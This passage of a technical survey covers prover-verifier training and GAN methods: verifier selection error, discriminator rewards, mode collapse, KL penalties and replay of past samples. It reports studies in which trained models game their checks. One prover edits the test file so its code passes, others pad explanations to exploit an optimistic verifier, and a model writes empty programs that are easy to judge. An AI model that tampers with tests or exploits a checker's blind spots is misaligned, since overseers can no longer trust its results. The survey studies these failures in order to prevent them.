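Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, avoided the need for a panel by choosing a task with an exact answer. A set of rules allows or blocks a request based on ten features, such as the user's role. The prover must explain the decision by citing the features that caused it. There are only 124,416 possible requests, so a program can work out exactly which features matter.

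The true score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, minus penalties for excessive length or a wrong decision. Precision is the share of cited features that matter, and recall is the share of necessary features that the explanation cites. If three features matter and the explanation cites those three and five others, precision is 3/8 and recall is 1, so the score is 0.55 before any penalties.

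The researchers then replaced this score with scores from worse verifiers, most of which were conventional programs rather than learned models. They trained a 4-billion-parameter prover against each one for 150 steps. The prover's true score was 0.731 before training. Where the table gives two results, they come from separate runs.

| What the verifier rewarded | Final true score | What happened |
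|---|---|---|
| The true score | 0.838, 0.905 | The explanations improved |
| Citing enough features to settle the decision | 0.667, 0.639 | The prover added irrelevant features |
| Recall without precision | 0.692 | The prover added irrelevant features |
| The right decision, whatever the explanation | 0.714 | Almost every answer scored the same, so 137 steps taught nothing |
| The true score, with a 15% chance of misreading each feature | 0.678, 0.648 | Noise weakened the signal |
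| The true score under rules with one rule missing | 0.875, 0.840 | No clear harm |
| The true score, with a language model reading the explanation | 0.865 | No clear harm |

The verifier in the second row would give a perfect score to the explanation with five irrelevant features. By the end of training, it scored the prover's explanations of new decisions at 0.940, while their true score had fallen to 0.667.

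Arunkumar and colleagues also measured each verifier's selection error, the probability that it prefers the worse of two explanations. They write $s$ for this error and $u$ for the share of training steps in which the scores differed enough to teach the prover anything. The damage, meaning the loss of true score compared with training on the exact score, was roughly

$$\text{damage} \approx \beta\, s\, u$$

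The researchers measured these selection errors after the runs finished, so the formula describes the results but did not predict them. The constant $\beta$ was 1.81 for optimistic verifiers, which score explanations too highly on average, and 0.77 for pessimistic ones. A prover can find and repeat whatever an optimistic verifier overrates, whereas a pessimistic verifier mostly discourages good explanations. In prover–verifier game terms, optimism is a failure of soundness and pessimism is closer to a failure of completeness.

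The researchers recommend a pessimistic verifier when a choice is unavoidable, but their results support this less firmly than the recommendation suggests. Noise of 15%, which made the verifier pessimistic, caused a loss of about 0.21 points, almost the same as the 0.22 lost with the verifier that ignored irrelevant features. Optimism was worse only relative to the selection error. In a second implementation, the two constants kept their order but fell to 0.57 and 0.18. The damage from ignoring irrelevant features also shrank, to between 0.02 and 0.10, and five planned tests did not identify the cause.

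The weak verifier in the rubric study fits the pattern. On the untrained model's scientific answers, it wrongly credited 19.8% of items and wrongly rejected only 4.4%. Neither study retrained a verifier on the answers that fooled it, so neither shows how much of the damage retraining would have prevented.

### Adding a discriminator for human-likeness

*Right in the Right Way* proposes another defence, which keeps a correctness reward but adds a discriminator trained to tell the prover's answers from human ones. The prover's reward is

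$$R = \mathbb{1}_{\text{correct}} \times D$$

where $D$ is the discriminator's estimate of the probability that the answer came from a person. A wrong answer earns nothing, however human it looks. The discriminator trains alongside the prover, so it can learn to recognise new habits.

Training with the discriminator raised the share of buggy programs repaired successfully from 50% to 65%. A prover trained on correctness alone was about as accurate but tended to rewrite the whole program, while the one trained with the discriminator made small changes like those of human programmers. In story writing, the share of generated stories that a language model preferred to human ones rose from 2% to 22%.

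In the most relevant experiment, the prover could tamper with the correctness check. It was given an arithmetic puzzle and had to return both a program and the file of tests for it, so it could earn the reward by changing the tests instead of solving the puzzle. The examples for the prover to imitate came from OpenAI's o4-mini rather than from people, and 10% of them contained this trick.

With the correctness reward alone, the prover learned to change the tests in almost every answer. Adding a KL penalty didn't prevent this, and the rate stayed above 96% at both weights the researchers tried. The penalty adds up changes in probability token by token, and an answer with altered tests can share most of its tokens with an honest one. If changing the tests takes five tokens that the reference model would each choose only 1% of the time, a weight of 0.01 gives a penalty of about 0.23, much less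 than the reward of 1.

With the discriminator, only 1% of answers used the trick, and true accuracy rose from 20% to 60%. The trick spread around step 30 but soon died out. The researchers think that once it became common, the discriminator learned to treat it as a sign that the prover had written the answer.

Multiplying the two rewards was important here. Suppose the discriminator gives an answer with altered tests a probability of 0.02, and the other reward is 1. The product is 0.02, but the sum is 1.02, so adding the rewards would still make the trick worthwhile. In the experiment, adding them did much worse than multiplying them on this task, but made little difference in bug fixing.

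The result is also better than an ideal discriminator should produce in theory. If a share $q$ of the prover's answers use the trick, an ideal discriminator gives those answers a score of $0.1/(0.1+q)$. At $q = 0.5$ the score is only 0.17, which fits the trick's decline. But at $q = 0.01$ it is 0.91, which should lead the prover to use the trick more often again, until it reached 10% of answers, as in the examples. The real discriminator may have kept treating the trick as suspicious after it had become rare, so a more accurate one might have been worse at keeping the prover from using it.

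This defence does little against a wrong solution that looks like a person's work. In bug fixing, training on the discriminator alone didn't improve accuracy, which suggests that it couldn't distinguish good repairs from bad ones. A subtle error by a sneaky prover would probably go undetected too. The discriminator can also rely on trivial features such as length. It did so heavily when given whole stories instead of summaries, and the length of the prover's stories fluctuated widely during training. The researchers say they reduced such instability through careful engineering but did not eliminate it.

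### What retraining the verifier can fix

A verifier that learns alongside its prover can correct an error only after the prover has exploited it. Kirchner's repeated rounds and how briefly the altered tests lasted both show this. Researchers can show that a particular attack no longer works within a given number of steps, but this does not establish soundness, which must also hold against attacks nobody has tried.

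Testing a verifier on more wrong solutions doesn't rule out blind spots that a prover could learn to exploit. If a verifier rejects all of 3,000 randomly sampled wrong solutions from one prover, we can be 95% confident that it would accept fewer than about 0.1% of that prover's wrong solutions. This bound no longer applies once the prover trains further, because training reinforces any rare wrong solutions that the verifier accepts.

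Retraining also can't fix a blind spot caused by limits on the verifier's input or ability. A network that received only the average of each block of pixels would miss the checkerboard however many examples it was trained on. A small language model that can't follow a calculation may be similarly limited. It can learn which phrases tend to accompany errors, but a prover can avoid those phrases.

Other blind spots come from the labels. Suppose a solution contains two mistakes that cancel out, and its final answer is right. Kirchner's program labels it correct, and each new verifier learns to accept it. None of the attacks on the verifier would reveal the problem, because the same program determines which solutions count as wrong. Someone would have to read the solution's reasoning to find it.

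## Mode collapse

A generator can lose variety even when the discriminator has no blind spots. A generator trained on pictures of animals might draw excellent cats and dogs but never a lizard, and no single picture would reveal this. *PacGAN* (Lin, Khetan and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes this kind of mode collapse from another, in which very different noise vectors produce the same picture. Either can occur without the other. For a prover, the question is whether it still produces many kinds of solution.

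### The best reply to a fixed discriminator

Suppose the discriminator is fixed and the generator is trained to raise its average score, $\sum_x p_{\text{gen}}(x)\,D(x)$. An average can't exceed the largest number in it, so the generator does best by putting all its probability on the highest-scoring output. If three kinds of picture score 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4, an even mixture averages 0.5 and the first kind alone averages 0.6. The average doesn't reward the generator for matching the real data, even if all three kinds are equally common there. Metz, Poole and colleagues (2016) conclude in *Unrolled Generative Adversarial Networks* that every generator step in ordinary GAN training is a partial collapse towards a single point.

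The discriminator then adapts. Suppose the data contain eight equally common kinds of picture and the generator produces only the first. By Goodfellow's formula, the optimal discriminator scores the first kind at $\frac{1/8}{1/8 + 1}$, or 0.11, and every other kind at 1. The generator then does best by switching entirely to another kind, the discriminator lowers its score for that kind, and the cycle repeats.

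Metz and colleagues demonstrated this with points in a plane, drawn from eight Gaussians (small round clusters) arranged in a ring. Under ordinary training, the generator put most of its points in one cluster, then moved to another, and never settled. When they trained a recurrent network to draw handwritten digits, it also cycled through digit-like blobs.

*Improved Techniques for Training GANs* (Salimans et al., 2016) explains why a collapsed generator does not spread out again. The discriminator judges each sample separately, so identical samples get identical gradients, which can move the samples together but can't separate them.

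### Unrolling

The generator would gain nothing by collapsing if its updates took the discriminator's response into account. In the example with eight kinds of picture, the game value against the optimal discriminator is −0.39 for a collapsed generator and −1.39 for one that covers all eight kinds. The lower value is better for the generator, which is trained to minimize it.

Unrolling approximates this foresight. Before each generator update, the program simulates $K$ discriminator steps, which take the discriminator's weights from $\theta_D$ to $\theta_D^K$. It then computes the generator's gradient through those steps:

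$$\frac{df_K}{d\theta_G} = \frac{\partial f(\theta_G, \theta_D^K)}{\partial \theta_G} + \frac{\partial f(\theta_G, \theta_D^K)}{\partial \theta_D^K}\,\frac{d\theta_D^K}{d\theta_G}$$

Here $f$ is the value of the game and $\theta_G$ are the generator's weights. The first term is the ordinary gradient against the updated discriminator, and it would be the generator's whole gradient if the discriminator were just trained for longer. The second term accounts for the discriminator's reaction to changes in the generator. If the generator moves more points into one cluster, the simulated discriminator lowers its score there, and the second term penalizes the generator for that in advance. The real discriminator then takes one ordinary step.

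With ten simulated steps, the generator soon covered the whole ring and stayed there. Metz and colleagues also counted how many of StackedMNIST's 1,000 digit combinations a generator produced:

| Simulated steps | Discriminator a quarter of the generator's size | Discriminator half the generator's size |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31 | 628 |
| 1 | 65 | 524 |
| 5 | 236 | 732 |
| 10 | 327 | 817 |

The networks were kept small because networks of a reasonable size covered all 1,000 combinations without unrolling. Results varied a lot between runs, so the dip after one step in the last column may be due to chance.

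Generators trained on small colour photographs produced equally good-looking pictures with and without unrolling. But random pairs of pictures from the ordinary generator tended to be more alike, pixel by pixel, than random pairs of real photographs, and simulating more steps narrowed this gap. The researchers also searched each generator for its closest match to individual training photographs. The generator with ten simulated steps had the best match for 61% of them, and the ordinary one for less than 1%.

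The compute needed for each training step grows in proportion to the number of simulated steps. In Kirchner's game, the verifier's response is a full training run, so unrolling all of it would be impractical.

### Judging samples in groups

Salimans and colleagues changed what the discriminator receives. In their method, minibatch discrimination, it still gives one verdict per picture, but it also gets a measure of how close that picture is to the others in the batch. A layer of the discriminator turns each picture $i$ into several short lists of numbers. For each list $M_i$, the program adds up

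$$o(x_i) = \sum_j \exp\big(-\|M_i - M_j\|_1\big)$$

where the double bars stand for the sum of the absolute differences between two lists. A picture at distance 0 adds 1 to the total, and one at distance 3 adds only 0.05. In a batch of near-copies the totals are high, which gives the discriminator a reason to reject them and the generator a gradient that pushes them apart.

PacGAN is a simpler method in which the discriminator receives $m$ samples at once, all real or all generated, and produces one output for the whole pack. Lin and colleagues prove that this penalises missing modes more heavily than other mismatches. Suppose the data contain ten digits in equal numbers. One generator leaves out two digits and produces the other eight equally often. Another produces five digits 6% of the time each and the other five 14% of the time each. The table gives the total variation distance, which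 is the largest possible gap between how often real and generated samples pass the same test.

| Generator | Distance for single digits | Distance for pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves out two digits | 0.20 | 0.36 |
| Makes all ten unevenly | 0.20 | 0.24 |

A discriminator that sees one digit at a time can distinguish both generators' output from real data equally well, but one that sees digits in pairs can more easily detect the generator that leaves some digits out.

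Lin and colleagues ran both methods and a plain GAN on the ring, on a grid of 25 clusters and on StackedMNIST. These are the average numbers of modes each generator covered over ten runs:

| Method | Ring (of 8) | Grid (of 25) | StackedMNIST (of 1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain GAN | 6.3 | 17.3 | 79 |
| Minibatch discrimination | 4.3 | 23.8 | 25 |
| Packs of two | 7.9 | 23.8 | 1,000 |
| Packs of four | 7.8 | 24.8 | 1,000 |

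Minibatch discrimination did well on the grid but badly elsewhere, which Lin and colleagues attribute to its sensitivity to settings. They also report that packing covered more of StackedMNIST than unrolling did, but they took the unrolling results from Metz and colleagues and trained their own networks five times as long.

The plain GAN found six of the ring's eight clusters here but only one at a time in the work of Metz and colleagues, so the severity of the collapse depends heavily on the set-up. *GAN Training Pitfalls* (Fuge, 2025), a course notebook, shows a collapse on a similar ring when the discriminator's learning rate is a hundred times the generator's. Another run, which limited the discriminator's slope, kept far more variety, but it used closer learning rates and lasted twice as long, so the limit may not explain the whole difference.

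Researchers disagree about how much of the problem comes from small batches. A batch of 64 pictures can contain at most 64 of StackedMNIST's 1,000 combinations, so at each step the networks learn nothing about most of them. On this view, which goes back to the work on BigGAN, larger batches might cure mode dropping, and small experiments can't show that the problem is unsolved. Experiments by Lin and colleagues suggest that batch size isn't the whole explanation. They used batches of 100 samples on the ring, and the plain GAN still lost clusters. A random batch of that size would miss one of the eight clusters only about once in 75,000 draws. Neither result shows what happens in a very large GAN.

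### A discriminator too small to notice

*Generalization and Equilibrium in Generative Adversarial Nets (GANs)* (Arora et al., 2017) proves that a generator of limited variety can satisfy every discriminator of a given size. Such a generator could memorise $m$ random real pictures and produce nothing else. For any one discriminator, the chance that the average score of these pictures differs from the average for all real pictures by more than $\epsilon$ is at most $2e^{-2m\epsilon^2}$. The number of meaningfully different discriminators with $p$ parameters grows only exponentially in $p$. If $m$ is around $p/\epsilon^2$, apart from a logarithmic factor, the chance of failing any one of them is so small that the memorised pictures probably satisfy them all.

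For a million parameters and $\epsilon = 0.1$, this gives about 100 million pictures. Giving the discriminator more real pictures doesn't help, because its size is what limits it. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), an account of deep learning theory, concludes that when a limited discriminator can't tell two distributions apart, they may be close, or the discriminator may be too weak to detect the difference.

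The theorem shows that such a generator exists, not that training finds it. To check real GANs, Arora and Zhang (2017), in *Do GANs actually learn the distribution?*, used the birthday paradox, the fact that a group of only 23 people has an even chance of containing two with the same birthday. If a generator produces $N$ pictures equally often, the chance of a duplicate among $M$ samples is about

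$$1 - \exp\left(-\frac{M^2}{2N}\right)$$

The test draws a batch of pictures, a program picks out the 20 most similar pairs, and a person checks whether any are duplicates. Repeating this shows how large a batch must be for duplicates to turn up half the time. Setting the probability of a duplicate to ½ gives $N = M^2/(2\log 2)$, or about $0.72M^2$, where $M$ is the batch size and $N$ is the number of distinct pictures the generator can produce, assuming all are equally likely.

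For DCGAN trained on about 200,000 photographs of celebrities, batches of 400 were enough. The formula gives about 115,000 different faces, while Arora and Zhang's rougher estimate, $M^2$, gives 160,000. Both figures are smaller than the training set. With batches of 640, the chance of a duplicate rose to 90%, which implies about 89,000 faces, so the two measurements roughly agree. ALI, a GAN with a different design, needed batches of 1,000, which implies roughly a million faces. The duplicates did not closely match any training photograph, so DCGAN was not simply memorising.

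The test is affected by how evenly a generator produces different faces, as well as by how many it can produce. If a generator drew one face 10% of the time and otherwise never repeated itself, duplicates would be common in batches of 20, even though the number of different faces was enormous. The generator would still be faulty, but because it drew one face too often, not because it lacked variety.

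Arora and Zhang also found that variety grew almost in proportion to the discriminator's size before levelling off, as the theorem suggests it might. They call this a crude first test, and when Lin and colleagues repeated it, they found a less regular pattern. As Lin's group enlarged a plain GAN's discriminator in three stages, the share of batches with duplicates fell from 100% to 42%, rose to 86%, then fell to 65%. With packs of two, the share never exceeded 33%.

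### How a KL penalty concentrates a prover

A large enough discriminator will eventually penalize missing modes, because the real data contain them. A verifier has no real data to compare against, so even a perfect one gives full reward to a prover that always writes the same correct proof, and does nothing to preserve variety. Packing several solutions into one input wouldn't change this, since every copy of a correct solution is still correct.

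The main thing that does preserve variety is the KL penalty, which charges the prover for moving away from its reference model. At the best trade-off, shifting a little probability from one solution to another gains nothing, so $R(z) - \beta\log\frac{\pi(z \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(z \mid x)}$ must be the same for every solution $z$. Rearranging gives

$$\pi^*(z \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(z \mid x)\,\exp(R(z)/\beta)}{Z}$$

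where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives the full derivation.

Suppose that the reference model writes solutions in one style 10% of the time and in another 90% of the time, and that the verifier scores the first style at 1 and the second at 0:

| Penalty weight $\beta$ | First style, $0.1 \times e^{1/\beta}$ | Second style, $0.9 \times e^0$ | Share of the first style |
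|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.9 | 23% |
| 0.1 | 2,203 | 0.9 | 99.96% |

At the weight of 0.001 that Kim and Lee used, a difference of 0.01 between the scores would have the same effect as shown in the last row.

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that this optimum gives every output some probability, and concludes that the penalty prevents mode collapse. But that probability can be tiny. In the second row of the table, the second style has a probability of 0.04%, so a prover that samples eight solutions per problem would include it in about one group in 300. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) more accurately describes the penalty as opposing collapse and needing careful tuning. The pressure to collapse comes from maximising the average reward, as it does for a generator that faces a fixed discriminator.

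Under the formula, solutions with equal scores keep their original proportions, but training does not always preserve them. *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) analyses a simple model that repeatedly chooses from a fixed set of options. Without a KL penalty, and with small enough steps, both GRPO and the older algorithm REINFORCE end up on a single option with probability 1.

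*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that a weak KL penalty can also worsen collapse when the prover can't reach the ideal mixture. Suppose a prover earns 1 for each correct solution. It can write varied solutions that are 95% correct, with a KL divergence of 0.1 from the reference model, or repeat one solution that is always correct, with a divergence of 5. At $\beta = 0.1$, the varied solutions score 0.94 after the penalty and the repeated one scores 0.50. At $\beta = 0.001$, the repeated solution scores higher, 0.995 to 0.950. No real prover can produce every correct solution and nothing else, so a weak penalty favours the few it can write reliably.

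The evidence from training runs mostly agrees. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) reports that the variety of a model's outputs falls continuously without a KL penalty. With a penalty, the model keeps some of that variety but becomes less accurate on its training problems, and a weak starting model may learn too little. By contrast, *RL Tango* (2025), which trains a prover and a verifier together, claims that the prover's solutions grow more diverse and gives this as one reason the verifier keeps improving.

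Ordinary training curves aren't enough to tell whether a given run has collapsed. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) points out that a collapsed model's outputs can each score well, so researchers have to measure variety across many outputs.

### Collapse and overoptimisation

Overoptimisation means training so hard on an imperfect score that the score rises while real quality falls. Whether GAN mode collapse is related to it is also disputed. The argument for a connection is that a model optimised against another model's judgement is pushed towards outputs where that judgement is wrong. The argument against is that loss of variety is a separate effect, and that a GAN's discriminator keeps learning from new samples, whereas the judge in the standard overoptimisation experiments learns only from the original model's outputs.

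The KL formula supports separating them, because a prover can collapse onto one style that really is the best, with no error in the score. But the same concentration magnifies the effect of a small error. Suppose the reference model is equally likely to write any of 100 correct solutions and one wrong one, and the verifier scores the wrong one 0.01 higher. At $\beta = 0.001$, the wrong solution gets 99.5% of the probability, compared with 1% if the verifier had scored all 101 equally.

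### What each role loses

A helpful prover may need only one good way to explain a solution. A student who asks how to solve an equation wants one clear method, so the student loses nothing if the prover always gives the clearest one. But if all the correct solutions in the verifier's training data look alike, the verifier may learn to reject correct solutions that look different. *Cross-Agent Learning Signals Enable Coordinated Role-Decomposed LLM Training* (2026) deals with a similar problem in a related game, where one model searches for evidence and another answers from it. The method adds noise to the evidence in training so that the answering model doesn't learn to turn down questions it could have answered.

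Collapse defeats the purpose of a sneaky prover, which is to expose the errors a verifier accepts. Suppose a verifier would accept eight kinds of error. The sneaky prover's best reply is to use only the kind that scores highest, so the next verifier sees many examples of that kind and few of the other seven. The prover then moves on to a second kind, like the generator on the ring, and it could take eight rounds to expose errors that a more varied prover would expose in one. If training stops earlier, the remaining kinds go untested. Real provers are probably less extreme, because the most convincing error differs from problem to problem.

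The GAN remedies make more sense for a sneaky prover than for a helpful one. GRPO already samples several solutions to each problem, so a program could compare the sneaky solutions and lower the reward for those that repeat the same error, much as minibatch discrimination does. The birthday test could then measure the variety of errors. If half of all batches of five wrong solutions contain two with the same kind of error, the prover regularly uses roughly 18 kinds.

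### When the two roles share rewards

A different sort of collapse can occur when one model plays both the prover and the verifier. Singh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *V1*, train a language model to write programs and also to judge pairs of its own programs. A program earns 1 if it passes every test and 0 otherwise. For each pair, the model gives each program a score $v$ between 0 and 1, and earns

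$$r = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{i \in \{A,B\}} \mathbb{1}\big(|v_i - y_i| \le 0.2\big)\,\big(1 - |v_i - y_i|\big)$$

where $y$ is 1 for a correct program and 0 for an incorrect one. A score within 0.2 of the truth earns between 0.8 and 1, and any other score earns nothing. Training adds the two kinds of reward together and uses no KL penalty.

The threshold of 0.2 is meant to prevent what Singh and colleagues call the "Safe Bet" collapse. Without it, they report, the model learns to score every program near 0.5, which is never badly wrong but is uninformative. Their explanation is incomplete, because hedging doesn't earn a higher average reward than committing to the likelier answer. If the model gives a program a 70% chance of being correct, a score of 0.5 earns 0.5 and a score of 1 earns 0.7 on average. Hedging does equally well only when the model gives both outcomes equal odds, as may often be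 the case early in training. With the threshold, a score of 0.5 earns nothing, so even guessing 0 or 1 earns more on average.

In the second failure, the "Empty Solution" loop, the model may start to write empty or obviously wrong programs because they are easy to judge. Suppose it solves a hard problem 10% of the time and earns 0.6 on average for judging its real attempts. If the two rewards count equally, it averages 0.7 in total. An empty program earns 0, but judging it correctly earns 1, so the model gets more reward by not attempting the problem. Singh and colleagues prevent this by training the model to judge only on pairs that contain at least one correct program. Such a pair can still include an empty program, but a model that wrote only empty programs would get no reward for judging.

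A GAN's zero-sum objective does not predict this loop. The discriminator can easily reject a blank picture, and its gain is the generator's loss, so training pushes the generator away from blank pictures. The loop needs a player that is rewarded when its own work is easy to reject, and neither of Kirchner's provers is. A helpful prover gets no extra reward when the verifier confidently rejects its solution, and a sneaky prover is rewarded when the verifier accepts its solution.

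## Forgetting, and training against past opponents

A generator that moves from mode to mode can return to one it abandoned long ago, but this works only if the discriminator no longer rejects samples from that mode. Each discriminator update normally uses fakes from the current generator alone, so nothing in the loss preserves the ability to reject earlier fakes. The usual remedy is to keep training against past opponents. Prover–verifier training also relies on this remedy, which suits a verifier better than a discriminator.

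### How a discriminator forgets

Neural networks often lose old skills when they train on a new task, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. Thanh-Tung and Tran (2018), in *Catastrophic forgetting and mode collapse in GANs*, showed that this happens even when a GAN trains on only one dataset. Whenever the generator changes, the discriminator's task changes slightly, because the discriminator has to tell new fakes from the data and no longer receives the old fakes.

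In one experiment, a small GAN was trained on eight clusters arranged in a ring. The generator's points bunched together and circled the ring, as in the experiments on mode collapse. The discriminator gave higher scores to points farther from the bunch, whether or not they were real. At step 3,500 it classified the fakes from step 3,000 as real. *Generative Adversarial Network Training is a Continual Learning Problem* (2018) offers the same explanation, that a collapsed generator can revisit old modes because the discriminator has forgotten the earlier fakes.

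In another experiment, Thanh-Tung and Tran saved generated images of handwritten digits and tracked the discriminator's scores for them from step 10,000 to step 200,000. An ordinary discriminator's score for the same image varied as if at random. A discriminator trained with a gradient penalty kept scoring the images below 0.5, so it continued to reject them as fake.

The penalty helps because it makes each real image a local peak in the discriminator's score. A peak scores the real image above nearby fakes in every direction, so the discriminator doesn't need to unlearn it when the generator's fakes change. Checking a calculation would be a similarly reusable skill for a verifier, since it works on any prover's solutions. A verifier that relies on one prover's habits has much more to relearn when the prover changes.

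Thanh-Tung and Tran tested the effect of a single old sample on the Dirac-GAN, in which every real sample is the number 0. They gave the discriminator a hidden layer of two units, enough to form a peak, and let a high score mean "real". If the only fake is at 1, the best discriminator slopes both units the same way, because that separates 0 from 1 most strongly. The score then falls steadily from left to right, so an old fake at −1 scores higher than the real sample, and the generator moves back towards it. When they added one old fake from the other side of 0 to the training data, the discriminator formed a peak at 0 by step 10, and the generator settled close to it.

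The original Dirac-GAN discriminator, a straight line through 0, could not have used the extra sample, because any slope that lowers the score at 1 raises it at −1. Old samples therefore help only if the network can reject all of them at once, and a very weak verifier may not be able to.

### Buffers, averages and fictitious play

Shrivastava, Pfister and colleagues (2016), in *Learning from Simulated and Unsupervised Images through Adversarial Training*, stored old samples in a history buffer. Their generator, the refiner, made computer-rendered pictures of eyes look like photographs, so that another network could learn from them to estimate where a person is looking. Half the refined pictures in each discriminator batch came from the current refiner and half from the fixed-size buffer. After each step, new pictures replaced a random part of the buffer.

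The gaze-estimating network's average error was 7.8 degrees with the buffer and 12.2 degrees without it. Training on the unrefined pictures gave an error of 11.2 degrees, so refinement without the buffer was worse than no refinement. Refinement without the buffer also left obvious artifacts around the corners of the eyes.

Random replacement gradually removes old pictures from the buffer. If the buffer holds 5,120 pictures and each step replaces 256 of them, or 5%, half the pictures from any one step are gone after about 13 steps, though a few last much longer.

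Historical averaging, which Salimans and colleagues proposed, stores no samples. It adds a term to each player's loss that grows as the player's weights $\theta$ move away from their average so far:

$$\Big\|\theta - \frac{1}{t}\sum_{i=1}^{t}\theta[i]\Big\|^2$$

Here $\theta[i]$ are the weights at step $i$. When two players circle an equilibrium, their average position is near the centre, so the term pulls them inwards. It requires storing only one running average per player. Salimans and colleagues found that this method reached the equilibrium in simple games where ordinary gradient descent went into long orbits. But averaging the weights of past networks does not preserve what each network could do, so a discriminator near the average may still accept an old fake.

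The idea loosely follows fictitious play, an older method in which each player makes the best reply to the average of its opponent's past moves. When both numbers in the Dirac-GAN must stay between −1 and 1, training each player to completion against only the latest opponent makes them cycle forever. Under fictitious play, the generator still jumps between −1 and 1, but its average approaches 0. If the generator starts at 1 and both players repeat their last move when their options are tied, the average is 0.60 from 0 at round 5, 0.38 at round 13 and 0.22 at round 41. The average takes about 200 rounds to stay within 0.1 of 0, whereas prover–verifier experiments have run for fewer than ten.

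*Fictitious GAN* (Ge, Xia and colleagues, 2018) applied this to deep networks by training each discriminator against a mixture of past generators and each generator against a mixture of past discriminators. The paper proved that the average of the generators' outputs eventually matches the data, but not that the last generator's output does.

| Method | What it stores | Main cost or weakness |
|---|---|---|
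| History buffer | Past outputs | Fewer current samples in each batch |
| Historical averaging | One average of each player's weights | No direct practice on old fakes |
| Fictitious play | Past networks | Memory, and the computation to run them |
| Elastic weight consolidation | Earlier weights and a measure of each one's importance | Less freedom to change the important weights |
| Gradient penalty | Nothing | Extra gradients to compute |

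Thanh-Tung and Tran consider stored samples inefficient for high-dimensional data, because the number needed to represent a distribution grows exponentially with its dimension. A grid with ten levels per dimension needs 1,000 points in three dimensions and 10 billion in ten. A verifier may need fewer samples, because it only has to learn from enough examples of each kind of error, not reconstruct an old prover's whole distribution.

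They also tried giving real samples more weight in the discriminator's loss, a remedy that needs no memory. A weight of ten raised the average Inception Score, a measure of how recognisable and varied generated pictures are, from 2.05 to 3.38 over ten runs on small colour photographs. Weighting correct solutions this heavily would be risky for a verifier, because one that minimised cross-entropy would give a solution with an even chance of being correct a score of 10/11, or about 0.91.

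### How two designs mix past provers

Kirchner and colleagues reset the verifier every round, so historical averaging and other methods that protect old weights would not apply to it. The new verifier can learn about earlier provers only from their stored solutions.

Only the verifier trains as in fictitious play, by learning from a mixture of past provers. Each new prover faces only the latest verifier, so a helpful prover gets no reward for writing solutions that earlier verifiers would also accept.

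The total number of solutions per problem stays the same from round to round, so adding a prover reduces the number of solutions from the others. The ratio between the provers' shares was the main hyperparameter that Kirchner and colleagues tuned. They chose it by checking whether their verifier with a thousandth of the prover's compute became more robust over the rounds. So the growing robustness they report at that size is partly a result of this selection, although the same ratio also worked for some larger verifiers. They tuned a separate ratio for the version in which the verifier's score is the whole reward.

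In the decoupled game, Kim and Lee give round $i$ a weight proportional to $2^i$, counting from 0. With four rounds, the weights add up to 15:

| Round | Weight | Share of the verifier's data | Share if all rounds counted equally |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 6.7% | 25% |
| 1 | 2 | 13.3% | 25% |
| 2 | 4 | 26.7% | 25% |
| 3 | 8 | 53.3% | 25% |

The newest round supplies just over half the data however many rounds there are, but the share from each older round shrinks quickly. With eight rounds in the mixture, round 0 supplies only 0.4%. If all eight rounds had equal shares, the newest prover would supply only 12.5%, and the verifier might not get enough examples of that prover's latest trick. Kim and Lee do not report results for other weightings, so it is unclear how much their choice of weighting matters. Both designs take little compute to run, since only the newest prover has to write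 new solutions.

### Persistent negatives

In *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation*, researchers at Meta AI ran a controlled comparison of distillation with and without old samples. They added a replay pool to Generative Adversarial Distillation (GAD), in which a discriminator compares a student's answers with a teacher's. The discriminator learns to give low scores to the student's answers, which are called negatives.

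The problem starts with the score that the discriminator is trying to learn. If $\tau(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the teacher gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$, and $q(y \mid x)$ is the frequency of that answer among the negatives, the best possible score is

$$r^*(x,y) = \log\frac{\tau(y \mid x)}{q(y \mid x)} + c(x)$$

where $c(x)$ is the same for every answer to the prompt. In ordinary GAD, $q$ is the current student $\pi_t$, so the ideal reward changes every time the student does. The Meta researchers replace it with a mixture:

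$$q_t = (1-\rho)\,\pi_t + \rho\,h_t$$

Here $h_t$ is the distribution of the stored answers and $\rho$ is their share of the discriminator's batch. Each training step then works as follows:

1. The student writes eight new answers to each prompt.
2. The program pairs them with the teacher's answers to the same prompts.
3. It fills the discriminator's batch of 256 comparisons, half with new pairs and half with random pairs from the pool, and updates the discriminator.
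4. The updated discriminator scores only the new answers, and GRPO uses those scores to update the student.
5. The new pairs enter the pool, which keeps the latest 4,096.

Early in training, when the pool is too small to fill its half of the batch, new pairs make up the difference. Stored pairs replace new ones, so the method needs no more discriminator training than GAD.

The paper illustrates the effect with two kinds of answer. The teacher gives A 80% of the time and B 20%, while the current student gives A 20% and B 80%. The ideal score for A is then higher than the score for B by $\log 16$, or 2.77. If the stored answers are half A and half B and $\rho$ is ½, the negatives are 35% A and 65% B, and the gap falls to

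$$\log\frac{0.8/0.35}{0.2/0.65} = \log 7.43 \approx 2.01$$

The paper presents this as a less extreme reaction to one version of the student. But with only two kinds of answer, the smaller gap doesn't affect training, because GRPO divides by the spread of the scores. In a group with two A answers and six B answers, the advantages are 1.73 and −0.58 whether the gap is 2.77 or 2.01. The paper acknowledges that the pool matters only when it changes the order or relative spacing of the scores.

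That can happen with three kinds of answer. Suppose that the student used to hallucinate (make up facts) and now mostly refuses to answer. These figures are invented:

| Answer | Teacher | Student now | Stored answers | Ideal score without the pool | Ideal score with the pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 80% | 40% | 40% | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Hallucinated | 10% | 5% | 55% | 0.69 | −1.10 |
| Refusal | 10% | 55% | 5% | −1.70 | −1.10 |

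The pool keeps the score for hallucinations low. Without it, even a perfect discriminator would score them as highly as correct answers because they had become rarer than in the teacher's output. They could then return even though the discriminator had forgotten nothing.

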